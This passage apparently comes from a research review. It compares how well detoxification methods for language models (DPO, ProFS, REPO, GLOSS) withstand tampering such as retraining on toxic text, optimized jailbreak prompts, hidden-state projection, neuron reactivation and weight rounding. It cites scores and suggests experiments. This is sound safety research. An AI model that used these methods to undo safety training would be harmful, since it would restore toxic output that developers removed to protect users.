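Earlier research on attacks found that brief further training can restore abilities that safety training or unlearning had suppressed. Other researchers found that automatically optimized prompts can bypass safety training.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues applied both kinds of attack to versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2B that had been detoxified using Lee and colleagues' preference pairs. They report that their own method, REPO, withstood the attacks and that existing methods, including DPO, did not. REPO also had a lower toxicity score before any attack. On the toxic half of the dataset, it scored 0.096 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

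Another test used projection to try to undo the detoxification. It involved calculating the average difference between the original and detoxified models' hidden states, then removing that direction from the detoxified model's hidden states as it ran. After DPO, this removes much of the shift that keeps the output clean, in a similar way to subtracting a steering vector.

The same test should not work on the first layer that ProFS edits. The average offset at that layer lies inside the toxic subspace, because the edit changed nothing else. Deleting that direction from the hidden state would remove toxic content that earlier layers added, but it cannot restore the component that the edit removed. In later layers, the offset also includes indirect effects of the edit, so the outcome is harder to predict.

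This test and the optimized prompts both use the original model as a guide. An attacker who has the original already has a toxic model, so these tests are more informative about what a detoxified model still contains than about realistic threats. Retraining, by contrast, requires only the detoxified weights.

REPO's success gives some indirect support to the idea that removal is more robust than suppression. But REPO trains the whole network to erase toxic features, whereas ProFS edits only some MLP layers. Two of the methods that failed, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning and Circuit Breakers, also act on hidden states, so intervening inside the model is not enough to make it robust.

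Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not include weight projection in their comparison. Duan and colleagues tested one such method, GLOSS, against two kinds of optimized prompt on three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The edited models stayed much less toxic than the unedited ones, and the largest was the most resistant. Duan and colleagues suggest that deleting the toxic directions disrupts the search for effective prompts.

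Their discussion compares GLOSS with untreated models, not with DPO, so we can't tell from it which method is more robust. They also don't specify whether they optimized the prompts against the edited model, which would be the harder test.

The scores come from Detoxify, which may miss harmful content in polite language. In one test without an attack, the prompt described a man shoving his hand somewhere. The edited Qwen3 14B continued with him taking a woman's phone and trying to kiss her, which scored only 0.172. The unedited model's more explicit continuation scored 0.986.

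A search found no experiment that tested a projected model and a DPO-tuned model against the same attack, and none that retrained a projected model on toxic text. The word "robust" in the title of the ProFS paper refers to tolerance of mislabeled pairs, not resistance to tampering. Any claim that projection is more robust than DPO is therefore an inference from the algebra. The inference is strong for changes to the keys and gates of edited layers but weak for retraining and unusual prompts.

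On GPT-2, ProFS and a fully trained DPO model have different toxicity scores before any attack, so a direct comparison would first require adjusting the two treatments until the scores match. One could then retrain both models on the same toxic texts and count the steps each takes to return to the original toxicity level. Repeating this on a model with two random directions deleted would show whether the choice of directions matters.

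### Whether thinly spread changes are fragile

Yang and colleagues offer another reason to expect DPO to be fragile. For most neurons, DPO changed the average activation by only 0.66% in Llama 3.1 8B and by up to 16.71% in Mistral 7B. They conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. This is their interpretation of the measurements, and they did not test it by disturbing the models.

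Whether they are right depends on the kind of disruption. Suppose DPO lowers the toxic contribution of each of GPT-2's 98,304 neurons by 0.00001 on average, for a total of 0.98. Random disturbances of that size in every neuron would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.003, so they would have to be roughly 300 times larger to offset DPO. Real shifts vary widely around their average, so disturbances as large as a typical shift would matter more, but they would be about as likely to lower toxicity as to raise it.

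Coordinated changes are more dangerous. Reversing the 1% edit that Yang and colleagues used to match DPO might raise toxicity by a similar amount. That edit also makes small changes across most of the network, so if this is enough to make a method fragile, the edit is fragile too.

The reactivation test on GPT-2 doesn't support the argument from thinness either. Lee and colleagues made large changes to seven carefully chosen neurons rather than small changes to arbitrary ones. Their result depends on the toxic value vectors surviving DPO, so it could have been the same if DPO had made a few large changes elsewhere and left those vectors alone.

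Rounding the weights would be a practical test of fragility, since developers often store them at lower precision to save memory. Rounding changes all the weights slightly without targeting toxicity. If DPO's protection is as fragile as Yang and colleagues suggest, rounding should raise toxicity more in a DPO-tuned model than in a projected one.
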